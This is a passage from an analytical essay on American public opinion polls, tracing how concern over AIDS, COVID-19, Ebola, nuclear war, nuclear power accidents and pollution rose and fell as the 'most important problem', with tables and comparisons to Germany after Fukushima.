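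The table contains only one poll from 1987 and one from 1988, and its compilers left out some problems with few mentions. A brief reading of 4% or 5% could therefore be missing, but a reading near the 23% who named war and international tension in April 1987 is much less likely to be.

In the same polls, drug abuse rose from 2% in January 1985 to 38% in November 1989, so AIDS did not stay low because economic and foreign problems crowded out every other issue. Rogers, Dearing and Chang noted that drug deaths had not risen in the years when drugs became a leading issue, so AIDS was not the only problem whose priority did not match its harm.

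### COVID-19: 13% to 45% in a month

Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. The share of Americans who named the new coronavirus as the country's most important problem rose from 13% in early March 2020 to 45% on April 1–14. Gallup found only one significantly higher peak since 2001, the 58% who named the economy in November 2008. The 46% who named terrorism in October 2001 is statistically the same as the 45% for COVID-19.

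Between those two polls, the share of people naming the virus rose 32 points in about a month. Gallup's series for the coronavirus starts in March, but if almost nobody named it in early February, the average rise was about 22 points a month. The share naming terrorism had risen as far in one month, so COVID-19 took roughly twice as long.

The figures rose and fell several times after April 2020. The February 2021 figure comes from *Fewer Americans Cite COVID-19 As Most Important Problem* (2021), a post on the website of the Republican strategist Karl Rove, and the August 2020 figure comes from UPI. The dates of the June 2021 poll come from the Star-Telegram's *COVID is no longer biggest issue, Americans say in poll*. The other figures come from Gallup's own reports.

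| Poll | COVID-19 | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2020 | 13% | No state had yet told all residents to stay home |
| April 1–14, 2020 | 45% | Most of the country under stay-at-home orders |
| May 28–June 4, 2020 | 20% | Protests after the killing of George Floyd |
| July 1–23, 2020 | 30% | Infections rising again |
| August 2020 | 35% | |
| November 5–19, 2020 | 28% | More than 270,000 dead by the time Gallup reported |
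| February 2021 | 26% | Just after the peak in infections and deaths |
| April 1–21, 2021 | 20% | Millions vaccinated every day, restrictions loosening |
| June 1–18, 2021 | 8% | Vaccines widely available |
| July 2021 | 12% | Delta variant spreading |
| August 2–17, 2021 | 26% | Many hospitals at or near capacity |
| January 2022 | 20% | Omicron variant |
| March 2022 | 3% | Omicron wave over, Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

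Gallup's *Coronavirus Ticks Up as Most Important U.S. Problem* (2021) shows that the share of Americans naming coronavirus as the country's most important problem had risen from its low of 8% to 12% in the July 2021 poll. Many accounts date the low to that month because 8% was still the latest published figure in mid-July.

The time it took public concern about the virus to fall to half its peak depends on how one treats the rebounds. Concern first fell below half its peak in June 2020, less than two months after the peak. It rose back above half that summer, was below it again by April 2021, and was above it once more, at 26%, in August 2021, sixteen months after the peak. A single number for the decline in concern is therefore more misleading for an epidemic than for terrorism after 2001.

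### What the readings followed

Gallup's readings followed restrictions on daily life more closely than they followed deaths. The highest, 45%, came in April 2020, when most Americans were under orders to stay home. Gallup notes that infections and deaths peaked at the start of 2021, but the reading that February was only 26%, when more people were dying each day than in April 2020. Gallup (2021) linked the decline that spring to vaccination and the loosening of restrictions.

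August 2021 fits this pattern less well. The share naming COVID-19 more than tripled in two months, from 8% to 26%, even though states had not brought back stay-at-home orders and vaccines were available to every adult. People seem to have responded to whether the pandemic was getting better or worse, as well as to how bad it was. In June many had thought the worst was over, but the delta variant showed that it was not. That also helps explain why the high winter death toll produced no new peak in concern. By then Americans had been living with the virus for most of a year.

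Party divisions over COVID-19 grew with time and limited how far public concern could rise in later waves. In April 2020 the only notable difference Gallup found between groups was that slightly more Republicans named the economy as the country's most important problem. A year later 27% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans named the virus (each group including independents who leaned its way). By August 2021, during the delta wave, the Democratic figure had risen to 41%, while the Republican figure was almost unchanged at 12%. The parties also differed little on terrorism in early 2002 but widely by 2015.

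At the peak, COVID-19 displaced most other answers. Mentions of healthcare, which usually refer to costs and insurance, fell from 11% before the pandemic to 2% in July 2020, and mentions of immigration fell from an average of 18% in 2019 to 1%. Net economic mentions were only 13% in April and 9% in July, even though output shrank at a record rate that spring and unemployment soared. When Gallup asked directly about the economy in July, 33% of Americans rated it "poor". Gallup offered the theory that people saw the downturn as a symptom of the virus that would go away with it. Few of those who named the virus also mentioned the economy.

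Concern about the coronavirus fell most sharply in mid-2020. On May 25, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and video of his death set off protests across the country. Gallup reported that the share of Americans who named race relations as the country's most important problem rose from 4% in May to 19% in its May 28–June 4 poll, the highest since 1968. The share who named the coronavirus halved over the same period, to 20%. The similar size of the two changes suggests that concern about race relations displaced concern about the virus.

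The protests probably don't explain all of the drop in the share naming the virus, because states were also reopening in May. Fading protests are an even less likely explanation for the recovery in July. The share naming race relations fell only 3 points that month, to 16%, while the share naming the virus rose 10 points, almost entirely among Democrats, as infections increased. By August, the share naming race relations was 10%, and according to Gallup it stayed near that level into January 2021, more than double its level before Floyd's death.

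The last decline was the fastest. The share of Americans who named the virus fell from 20% in January 2022 to 13% in February and 3% in March, according to Gallup's table for that spring. Omicron infections were receding, and other problems were also taking the virus's place. Between January and March, mentions of the economy rose from 22% to 35%, chiefly because of inflation, and mentions of the situation with Russia rose from under 0.5% to 9%.

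### Ebola in the autumn of 2014

Ebola, a virus that often kills the people it infects, caused a large epidemic in West Africa in 2014. On September 30, doctors in Dallas diagnosed it in Thomas Eric Duncan, who had recently arrived from Liberia. He died in early October, and two nurses who had treated him caught the virus. In a Gallup poll on October 12–15, while dozens of Duncan's contacts were in quarantine, 5% of Americans named Ebola as the country's most important problem. That was as many as named education or ISIS and more than named terrorism, according to Gallup's *Ebola Debuts on Americans' List of Top U.S. Problems* (2014).

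Ebola was at 2% by November 6–9, so it had lost half its share in under a month. The samples were small, at 1,017 and 828 people, but even after allowing for Gallup's weighting, the fall is a little larger than chance would usually produce. Riffkin (2014), in *Americans Say Government, Economy Most Important Problems*, suggested that people saw the threat as less severe than in October. She also noted that immigration fell from 12% to 7% in October and returned to 13% in November, perhaps because Ebola had briefly overshadowed it.

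Many more Americans worried about Ebola than named it the country's most important problem. Pew Research Center's *Ebola Worries Rise, But Most Are ‘Fairly’ Confident in Government, Hospitals* (2014) found that the share worried that they or a family member would be exposed rose from 32% at the start of October to 41% by the third week. Ebola also stayed prominent for longer when people were asked only about health problems. In November, 17% named it as the most urgent health problem, almost level with the cost of care and access to it. Gallup's editor, Frank Newport, said in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Americans Think Ebola Is A Top Health Care Problem* (2014) that cost and access come up every year and that Ebola had "inserted itself well above cancer and obesity".

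By then, only four people had been diagnosed with Ebola in the United States, and one was still in treatment. Gallup's *Ebola Ranks Among Americans' Top Three Healthcare Concerns* grouped the Ebola scare with other health worries that spiked in one year and vanished by the next, along with bird flu in 2005, swine flu in 2009 and the anthrax letters of 2001. The share of Americans who named bioterrorism in answer to the health question fell from 22% in 2001 to 1% in 2002.

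### What separates the three diseases

Gallup happened to ask both of its questions in the same polls for each disease, which allows a direct comparison.

| Disease | Poll | Most urgent health problem | Most important problem facing the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | March 26–29, 1992 | 41% | 3% |
| Ebola | November 6–9, 2014 | 17% | 2% |
| COVID-19 | November 5–19, 2020 | 69% | 28% |

For every hundred people who called AIDS the most urgent health problem, about seven called it the country's most important problem. The figure was about twelve for Ebola and about forty for COVID-19. A disease can evidently rank first among health problems while very few people consider it the country's most important problem. Unlike AIDS, COVID-19 also became a prominent national concern.

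Fear of infection does not explain the difference. In October 1987, 20% of Americans were very concerned that they would get AIDS and another 22% were a little concerned. The total of 42% is nearly the same as Pew's 41% for Ebola, though the wording differed. In the published polls, both diseases stayed at 5% or below on the open question. Fear did not closely follow exposure either. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* from December 1985, 34% of people in the San Francisco area were concerned about AIDS as a personal health matter, compared with 57% in New York, although San Francisco had a very high rate of the disease. People in the San Francisco area were also more likely to call themselves well informed.

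COVID-19 disrupted daily life much more than AIDS or Ebola did. AIDS changed private behavior, but it did not close schools, offices or borders for the general public. In June 1987, 43% of Americans told Gallup that they avoided, or planned to avoid, people they suspected of having AIDS, and 28% said the same of public restrooms. Ebola put dozens of people in quarantine. COVID-19 shut businesses and schools across the country, so even people who did not fear the virus could lose a job or have a child at home because of it. However, disruption cannot explain the small gap between Ebola and AIDS in the polls. And because the COVID-19 restrictions arrived along with the first wave of deaths, we cannot tell from the polls how high COVID-19 would have risen without them.

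Beliefs about who was at risk were probably the main reason for the delay in making AIDS a priority. Editors gave the disease heavy coverage only when it seemed able to reach people like their readers. Public attitudes had changed less. In October 1987, 51% of Americans agreed that people with AIDS generally had themselves to blame, and 43% sometimes thought that the disease was a punishment for declining morals. Someone with that view could call AIDS the country's most urgent health problem and still think of it as happening to other people. COVID-19 was not seen at first as limited to particular groups, and it became a lower priority among Republicans once the parties disagreed about how dangerous it was.

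The government's spending on AIDS grew faster than the visibility of its response. Congress allocated nearly $190 million for AIDS research on the day Rock Hudson died, $70 million more than the administration had requested, according to Bennington-Castro. Funding then roughly doubled each year, to $1.59 billion in 1990, while AIDS stayed at or below 3% on Gallup's table. Funding alone evidently does little to make an issue a public priority, perhaps because most people never see the spending.

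A president's public statements may have more effect. Reagan said almost nothing about AIDS in public for six years. By contrast, President George H. W. Bush gave a televised address on drugs from the Oval Office in September 1989, holding up a bag of crack cocaine. In polls, mentions of drug abuse rose from 27% that May to 38% in November, then fell to 18% by the following July. This is a single case, and mentions had already been rising for four years before the speech. In 2020, the president's statements, the governors' orders and the first wave of COVID-19 deaths all came within a few weeks, so monthly polls cannot separate their effects.

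## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Terrorism and COVID-19 reached the top of Gallup's table after each had killed many Americans. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, so the public has had to judge the danger of nuclear war from crises, bomb tests, speeches and films. Public concern about nuclear war therefore gives some idea of how high a risk can rise as a priority before the catastrophe happens. Nuclear power has had accidents, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (March 1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (April 1986) and Fukushima in Japan (March 2011), so researchers can compare opinion before and after them.

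### Expecting another world war

In the 1950s and 1960s, Gallup often asked Americans whether another world war was likely within five years. The question did not mention nuclear weapons, but most people would have had them in mind. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than fifty studies, reported that 63% to 79% of Americans since 1946 had believed that any new major war would be nuclear. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reprinted the answers to Gallup's question from Smith's 1988 review of nuclear anxiety.

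| Poll | Thought a world war likely within five years | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | Korean War |
| December 1952 | 54% | Korean War, near its end |
| November 1957 | 34% | A month after the Soviet satellite Sputnik |
| August 1959 | 19% | Shortly before the Soviet leader visited the United States |
| July 1960 | 47% | After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane |
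| March 1961 | 32% | |
| September 1961 | 53% | A month after the Berlin Wall went up |
| April 1963 | 24% | Six months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1965 | 34% | American troops arriving in Vietnam |

Answers to Gallup's question about war followed relations between the American and Soviet governments more closely than changes in their weapons. Between 1951 and 1959, both countries built hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach America, yet the share expecting war fell from 76% to 19%. Between March and September 1961, the share rose 21 points, or 3.5 points a month. Gallup changed the wording several times, so small differences between polls mean little.

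People also feared the fallout from testing nuclear weapons. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how radioactive rain from weapons tests fell on Chicago in 1955 and how strontium-90, a radioactive element, turned up in wheat and milk in 1959. Scientists warned of leukemia and genetic damage, and a "full-blown fallout scare" followed. Yet 1959 was also the year when the fewest people expected a war. Americans could evidently be alarmed by a harm they thought was already in their milk while growing calmer about the much larger harm of war.

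In the early 1960s, Americans seem to have named foreign dangers as the top problem more often when more of them expected a war. In Smith's tables, international relations accounted for between 57% and 60% of answers to Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem in July 1960, when 47% expected a world war. The share was 42% in February 1961, a month before a poll in which 32% expected war. It was 63% in July 1961 and 60% in December, and in September, between those two polls, 53% expected war. These are only a few data points, and "international relations" covers much more than nuclear war, but they suggest that the fear of war was then part of what people meant when they named the country's most important problem.

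### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy told the country on October 22 and ordered a naval blockade, and the two governments reached a settlement on October 28. Smith calls it the closest the world has come to a nuclear world war. Gallup asked its open question several times that autumn.

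| Poll | Cuba | All international problems, including Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| June 1962 | under 1% | 35% |
| August 1962 | 2% | 51% |
| September 20–25, 1962 | 24% | 65% |
| October 19–24, 1962 | 25% | 66% |
| November 16–21, 1962 | 31% | 72% |
| December 13–18, 1962 | 21% | 61% |
| March 1964 | 4% | 28% |

Most of the rise came before anyone outside the government knew about the missiles. Cuba gained 22 points between August and late September, as newspapers reported a Soviet military build-up, Kennedy publicly warned Moscow twice, and the Senate authorized the use of force. It gained another seven points from late September to November, a period that includes the whole crisis. The polls probably missed the peak, because the October interviews began three days before Kennedy's speech and ended two days after it, and the next poll started almost three weeks after the settlement.

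Mentions of Cuba stayed above 20% through March 1963 and were down to 3% by September. They took between four and ten months to fall by half, compared with three months for terrorism after 2001. Smith writes that mentions of foreign affairs doubled from 35% in August to 72% in November, but his table gives the 35% for June. The increase from August was 21 points, from 51% to 72%.

These percentages are shares of responses, so they run lower than Gallup's published shares of respondents. For August 1966, Smith's table gives 47% for all international problems combined, while Gallup's historical list gives 69% for Vietnam and related answers. Part of that gap may come from differences in how answers were coded, but the 31% for Cuba still isn't directly comparable with the 46% for terrorism in 2001.

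Nuclear war had no separate category even in November 1962, a month after the Cuban Missile Crisis. That month, 21% of answers fell into the category "threat of war, the Cold War, atomic war, general", and another 3% were about war with Russia specifically. So at most about a quarter of answers named nuclear war directly.

In a smaller study, NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, questioned 547 residents of two small Illinois towns between October 27 and November 4, after first interviewing them that spring. The share who had thought about "the atomic bomb or fallout" in the previous week rose from 28% to 65%. Asked what had bothered them most that week, 41% mentioned Cuba, but only 2% of all the worries they listed were about surviving a war. Only 4% had done anything for their safety. People reported being slightly happier than in the spring, but among the quarter whose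 drinking changed that week, most drank more.

Smith uses this study to challenge the popular memory of a nation close to panic, which relies heavily on the recollections of students and other articulate people. He is probably right that later accounts exaggerate the panic. But the study is limited evidence of the national mood during the crisis, because it covered two small towns far from any obvious target, and most of the interviewing days came after the settlement. By then, 45% thought the crisis had made war with Russia less likely, while 28% thought it had made war more likely.

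In January 1963 NORC gave a national sample a list of eight issues and asked which was the most important facing the country. Communism in the United States came first with 31%, and the danger of a world war came second with 24%. Fallout shelters were chosen by 2%, and 41% chose them as the *least* important issue. Yet three years earlier, Gallup had found that 72% of Americans favored a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters.

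### The freeze movement and *The Day After*

Public attention to nuclear weapons faded after 1963, when a treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground. It returned around 1980, as relations worsened and both sides planned new missiles for Europe. The resulting movement called for a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to support the freeze.

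Fiske reports that 77% of Americans favored a mutual freeze, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. Support for seeking nuclear agreements with the Russians rose from 58% in 1975 to 71% in 1984, according to an earlier article by Smith. But the country was in a deep recession in the year of the great demonstration, and the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* found that both the public and national leaders put economic issues first, and that unemployment had replaced inflation as the leading problem. Wlezien found that in the years after 1973 a worsening economy lowered mentions of all other problems, so a movement that peaks in a recession will look weaker on the open question than it is.

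Some answers to that question still reflected concern about nuclear war. In April 1987, 23% of respondents named war and international tension, close to the 24% of answers about war in November 1962, though the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of answers. The 1987 category also includes conflicts with no nuclear element, so the share thinking of nuclear war was below 23% by an unknown amount.

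On November 20, 1983, about 100 million people watched ABC's broadcast of *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and its aftermath. Researchers had prepared to study its effects, and Fiske's review draws on more than a dozen studies. Viewers thought about nuclear war more often after the film and became more pessimistic about food, medical care, shelter and their own survival. People who had not watched also thought about it more, which suggests the surrounding news coverage caused the increase rather than the film. The increase faded within several weeks.

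*The Day After* did not measurably change viewers' opinions on arms control or defense spending, or their estimates of how likely a nuclear war was. It also did not produce a flood of letters to Congress or the White House. Some viewers called antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. A 1970 study of an earlier film about Hiroshima found a similar pattern. Studies of *The Day After* ranged from national samples to single classrooms but had very similar results on policy opinions, so that finding is fairly secure.

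Other events that autumn could also have drawn attention to nuclear war. The astronomer Carl Sagan was promoting the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and chill the Earth. Powell's master's thesis on the two events describes Sagan's campaign as an effort to sell the theory to the public. New American missiles were arriving in Europe in the same weeks. If all of this together made nuclear war more salient for only a few weeks, dramatic depictions of a future disaster seem to be weak trigger events.

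### Why people who expected a nuclear war did not name it

Many people in the 1980s thought the danger was real. At the end of 1983, Gallup found that 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989, that share had fallen to 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, the economics paper that reports these figures, also used telephone surveys from 1990 to show that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money. This correlation doesn't prove that fear reduced saving, but it makes it harder to dismiss the fear as something people said only to please an interviewer.

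Fiske, by contrast, concluded that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years, although people surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance within their lifetimes at about one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. Some of the difference from Gallup's 52% must come from the questions, since people also say "50%" when they have no idea. By either account, a great many people saw a substantial chance of a war that about 70% of Americans, by 1983, did not expect to survive. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who had a one-third chance of dying from it and seldom worried about it.

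One explanation is that people imagine nuclear war in the abstract. When Fiske and her colleagues asked people what they pictured, the answers were mostly general ("utter destruction") and focused more on ruined buildings than on dead people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering. Abstractness may well matter, but it cannot fully explain the lack of attention, because *The Day After* gave people concrete images and the increase in attention lasted only weeks.

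Another explanation is that people saw nothing they could do. People who took action against nuclear weapons had much the same opinions about them as everyone else, but they thought about the subject more often, on the order of several minutes a day, and believed that citizens could influence the government. Survivalists, who stocked food and built shelters, thought nuclear war was likely and impossible to prevent, and they did not report being worried. This explanation fits the polls fairly well, but it explains why people did not join organizations better than why they did not name a problem to a pollster, which takes almost no effort. Taking part in a movement may also strengthen the belief that taking part works.

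Some psychiatrists proposed a third explanation, that people were numb and had pushed the fear out of their minds because it was unbearable. Therapists found deep anxiety in some patients, but Fiske points out that these patients were not typical of the public and that nobody had yet combined long interviews with a representative sample. The idea is also hard to test, because its supporters can count both worry and its absence as evidence.

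The simplest explanation may be that Gallup's question asks about problems "today." In most months of the 1980s, deterrence was holding while people were losing jobs. In Wlezien's terms, the issue was enormously important, but the gap between what people wanted and what they had was small. This would also explain why concern about Cuba rose in 1962 when the danger was tied to a specific place and time, then fell after the settlement even as the number of warheads kept growing. If so, Yeager and colleagues' question about future problems, which greatly increased mentions of global warming, would also increase mentions of nuclear war.

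Public attention to nuclear weapons remained low after the Cold War ended. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) attributes differences between the public and national security officials partly to the public paying little attention to the subject and knowing little about it. Governments are paying more attention. Mian (2026) quotes states that have signed or joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which warn of the weapons' growing role in military doctrines, and notes that the United Nations has commissioned its first study of the effects of nuclear war since the 1980s.

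### Three accidents and American opinion

Americans liked nuclear power at first. Opposition began in the 1960s, first over the warm water that plants release into rivers and then over radioactive waste, which people feared partly because of the fallout from weapons tests. Even so, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, support stayed well above 50% until 1979. *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood thriller about a reactor close to meltdown, was released on March 16 of that year. Twelve days later, a cooling failure at Three Mile Island melted part of a reactor's core.

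Support then dropped below its old level, but Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* shows that at first more people still favored building new plants than opposed it, though by a narrower margin than before. It suggests that people could interpret the accident either way. Nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, so supporters saw a success, while opponents thought luck had prevented a catastrophe. An accident that each side can interpret in its own favor will change opinion less than its news coverage would suggest.

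We can't tell from the open question how many Americans made the accident a top priority, because the fuel shortages that followed the revolution in Iran came in the same months and energy as a whole became a leading concern. Pollsters asked more questions about energy in 1979 than in any year before, partly because of the accident and partly because of the shortages. People who answered "energy" that summer were more likely to be thinking of gas lines than of the reactor accident in Pennsylvania.

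The reactor at Chernobyl exploded and burned for days. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and some of the fallout landed in areas where nearly 400 million people lived. Some governments banned fresh milk and vegetables, while others reassured the public. Public opinion of nuclear power changed substantially in several European countries. Americans were farther away, and the U.S. nuclear industry could argue that its reactors, unlike Chernobyl's, had strong containment buildings.

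Gallup has asked since 1994 whether people favor nuclear energy as a source of electricity, which allows a cleaner test of Fukushima's effect on public opinion. An earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power on March 11, 2011, and three reactors melted down. A year later, a majority of Americans still favored nuclear energy. Gallup first found a majority opposed in 2016, with 54% against and 44% in favor (Common Dreams, 2016). In 2015, 43% were opposed and 51% in favor.

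No reactor had a notable accident in those twelve months. The seven-point fall in support was probably real, since it is a little more than two standard errors after accounting for Gallup's weighting. Much of it came from Republicans, whose support dropped from 68% to 53%. Cheap oil and gas are a more likely cause than a disaster five years earlier, because they made new sources of electricity seem less necessary.

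The shift did not last either. Bisconti (2022), in *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy*, found record support in a series that began in 1983. Her consultancy has long had ties to the nuclear industry, and the level of support depends on how she words her questions, so the trend is more useful than the level. The trend suggests that three accidents did not turn Americans permanently against nuclear power.

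### Did accidents end reactor building in the United States?

In *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter note that American utilities ordered no new reactors after Three Mile Island and canceled many existing orders. They argue that this happened mainly because activists, worried citizens and the mass media had gained influence over decisions about nuclear power, while most scientific experts still supported it.

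Orders for new US reactors fell by about 95% between 1973 and 1978, so the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 did not start the decline. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, the busiest year, 28 in 1974, four in 1975, and nine over the next three years, including two in 1978. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil embargo, while interest rates and construction costs were rising. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

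After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, companies kept building plants they had already begun, and the number of operating U.S. reactors grew from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. Less than a year after the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first such approval since 1978.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island raised the cost of finishing a plant and gave more people the power to block one. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year, then required new equipment, better operator training and an emergency plan for the area within ten miles of each plant. The planning rule gave local governments a kind of veto. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that people could not safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in emergency planning.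 The owner finished the plant at a cost of more than five billion dollars, but it never sold any power. In 1989 voters in Sacramento closed Rancho Seco, a working reactor with a poor operating record.

Local votes like these need a majority in only one county, so they can pass without a large share of the country naming nuclear power as its main problem. The accidents therefore had lasting effects through regulation and local politics, even though there is little sign that they made nuclear power a national priority for long. Reactor orders might have recovered in the 1980s without Three Mile Island, but a large recovery would have been unlikely because utilities had spare capacity and high borrowing costs for most of that decade.

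### Germany after Fukushima

The same accident had a much greater effect on policy in Germany, 9,000 kilometers away. In the autumn of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had decided to keep the country's reactors running longer than an earlier law allowed. The earthquake struck Japan on March 11, 2011 (Wolling and Arlt 2014, *Ein Erdbeben und seine (politischen) Folgen* ["An Earthquake and Its (Political) Consequences"]). Within days, Merkel suspended the extension for three months, pending safety checks. Her spokesman denied that the suspension had anything to do with the coming state elections (AFP 2011).

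On March 27 Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, a wealthy state that it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. The Greens' share of the vote doubled from 12% in the previous election to 24%. Merkel blamed the defeat on the debate about Fukushima, according to AFP. She had an interest in that explanation, since it put the cause outside her party's control. Baden-Württemberg had also spent the previous year in a bitter dispute about a new railway station in Stuttgart.

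In Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted on the same day and had no such dispute, the Greens rose from under 5% to 15%. The polling institute Forschungsgruppe Wahlen (2011) surveyed 15,953 voters at that election and found the party strongest among university graduates. The similar gains in the two states, about 12 and 11 points, suggest a national cause. Fukushima cannot be the whole explanation, because the Greens had been rising in national polls since the year before.

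The institute's regular poll, the Politbarometer, includes an open question on Germany's most important problems, but its figures are not directly comparable with Gallup's. Each person may give up to two answers. Agora Energiewende's *Klimaschutz und Energiewende bleiben auch 2020* charts the 2019 and 2020 results with a single category for the environment, climate and the country's shift to new energy sources. Such a category combines people who fear reactors with people who fear warming, some of whom would like to keep the reactors. The elections are therefore clearer evidence that Fukushima mattered to German voters, although people may vote for the Greens for many reasons.

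Merkel's government suspended the extension before the elections, without waiting for public pressure to build up, and at the end of June parliament voted by a large majority to close the last plant by 2022. bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, says that the speed surprised many people, and that the decision rested on a broad consensus and was a victory for citizens who had campaigned since the late 1960s. When the Fukushima accident happened, Germany already had a strong antinuclear party, decades of protest, its own memory of Chernobyl's fallout, and a contested decision only months old. France and Poland, which border Germany and received the same news from Japan, did not follow.

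## Pollution, ozone depletion and climate change

Environmental risks seldom become public priorities through a single, widely watched accident like the one that preceded Germany's decision to close its reactors. Between 1965 and 1970, pollution rose from near the bottom of a list of national problems to near the top, and no single disaster explains the rise. In the 1970s and 1980s, governments restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although answers to Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem show no sign that the public ever put the ozone layer first. Since 1989, between a quarter and nearly half of Americans have worried "a great deal" about climate change, but only about 1% now name it, or any other environmental problem, as the country's most important.

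### Pollution from 1965 to 1970

In 1965 Gallup showed a sample of Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should give the most attention in the next year or two. According to Resources for the Future, 17% chose reducing air and water pollution, which put it ninth, just behind highway safety. When Gallup asked again in late April 1970, 53% chose it, and only crime ranked higher, by three points.

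These figures are not comparable with answers to Gallup's open question, because people could pick three problems from a list of ten. If everyone had picked at random, each problem would have got 30%. Pollution's share was little more than half this chance level in 1965 and almost twice the chance level in 1970. The rise is far too large to be sampling error.

The increase averaged about 0.6 points a month. Gallup asked the question only twice, so the polls don't show how the pace varied, but it was probably faster at the end because the environment was still a minor political issue in 1968. Neither Richard Nixon nor Hubert Humphrey talked about it in that year's presidential campaign, according to the Mackinac Center's *Introduction* to a set of essays on Earth Day. If the whole rise came between that election and April 1970, it averaged about 2 points a month, which is still slow compared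 with the rise in concern about terrorism or COVID-19.

Most accounts of the rise begin with *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about the damage done by pesticides. It sold very well, but in 1965 pollution still ranked ninth out of ten. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, reports that only 28% of Americans considered air pollution a serious problem that year, and that a majority in a Harris poll from those years opposed higher taxes and prices to pay for a cleanup. Carson may well have prepared the public to care about pollution later, but this evidence suggests that her book did not make it a mass priority.

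Organized groups also helped make the environment a public priority. *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, a chapter from the historian Adam Rome's book, starts in the mid-1950s, when a handful of Democratic intellectuals asked what liberals should offer a country that had become rich. Many of them settled on protecting the environment, influenced by local activists and by experts in a growing number of professions. Rome writes that the activists did not act together until Earth Day. By then President Lyndon Johnson had backed several laws on clean air and pesticides, so the government had started work on the problem before it ranked high in any poll.

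In January 1969 an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and covered miles of beach with crude. In June the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, coated with oil and waste, caught fire. The fire probably became famous because people had already begun to care about pollution. The Cuyahoga had burned several times before, and a fire in 1952 did much more damage without making pollution a national issue. American Heritage, which describes flames five stories high, overstates the 1969 fire's influence in calling it a demonstration to the whole nation that the environment was near its limits.

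Neither accident killed anyone, and neither shifted public priorities as abruptly as the September 11 attacks did. The oil spill's largest effect may have been indirect. Senator Gaylord Nelson got the idea for Earth Day after visiting Santa Barbara, and on April 22, 1970, some 20 million people, a tenth of the population, took part. Gallup began its interviews days later, so the 53% partly reflects attention that activists had deliberately created, and it may have been the peak of concern about pollution. But Earth Day can't explain the whole rise, because numerous other polls in 1969 and 1970 also recorded it, according to Resources for the Future.

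### Fewer mentions and more worry

In Louis Harris polls that asked people to volunteer the two or three biggest problems they wanted the president or Congress to deal with, mentions of pollution and ecology dropped sharply after 1970. By 1977 most people named the cost of living and unemployment instead. Resources for the Future attributes the drop to these rival problems and to the news, which had given the environment little prominence since 1972 apart from the occasional oil spill. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs used the environment as his main example of how public attention to a problem rises and fades.

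Worry about pollution rose even as fewer people named it as a problem. In Harris's surveys, the share of people who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in the fall of 1976, and from 40% to 67% for water pollution. In 1977, after years of heavy spending on pollution control, 47% still thought the government spent too little on the environment, while 11% thought it spent too much. The same article reports that nearly six in ten people believed in 1976 that the country was making progress on air and water pollution. In Wlezien's terms, pollution was still important but was becoming less of a problem, so fewer people had reason to name it.

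A second wave of public concern came at the end of the 1980s. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on March 24, 1989, the news was already full of reports about global warming, the ozone layer and the loss of rain forests. Dunlap and Scarce (1991) reviewed a wide range of national polls in *Environmental problems and protection* and found that support for environmental protection had risen substantially. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who would put the environment ahead of economic growth rose from 61% in 1984 to 71% in 1990.

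This wave too had almost disappeared from answers to the open question a few years later. Bowman (1996), in *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day*, reports that CBS News and the *New York Times* asked people to name the most important problem in ten polls between January 1994 and January 1995, and the environment reached 1% in only one. In August 1995, interviewers recorded 26 different problems, and the environment was not among them.

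In a December 1994 survey that Bowman cites, Peter Hart Research asked voters which two or three issues had mattered to their choice that year, and 6% named the environment. When the rest were asked why they had not, 35% said that other issues were more urgent, 23% said that the candidates had not discussed it, and only 8% said that the country had already done enough. People are not always good at explaining their own answers, but these suggest that voters left out the environment more because of competition from other issues than because they were satisfied with what had been done.

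### How governments came to ban CFCs

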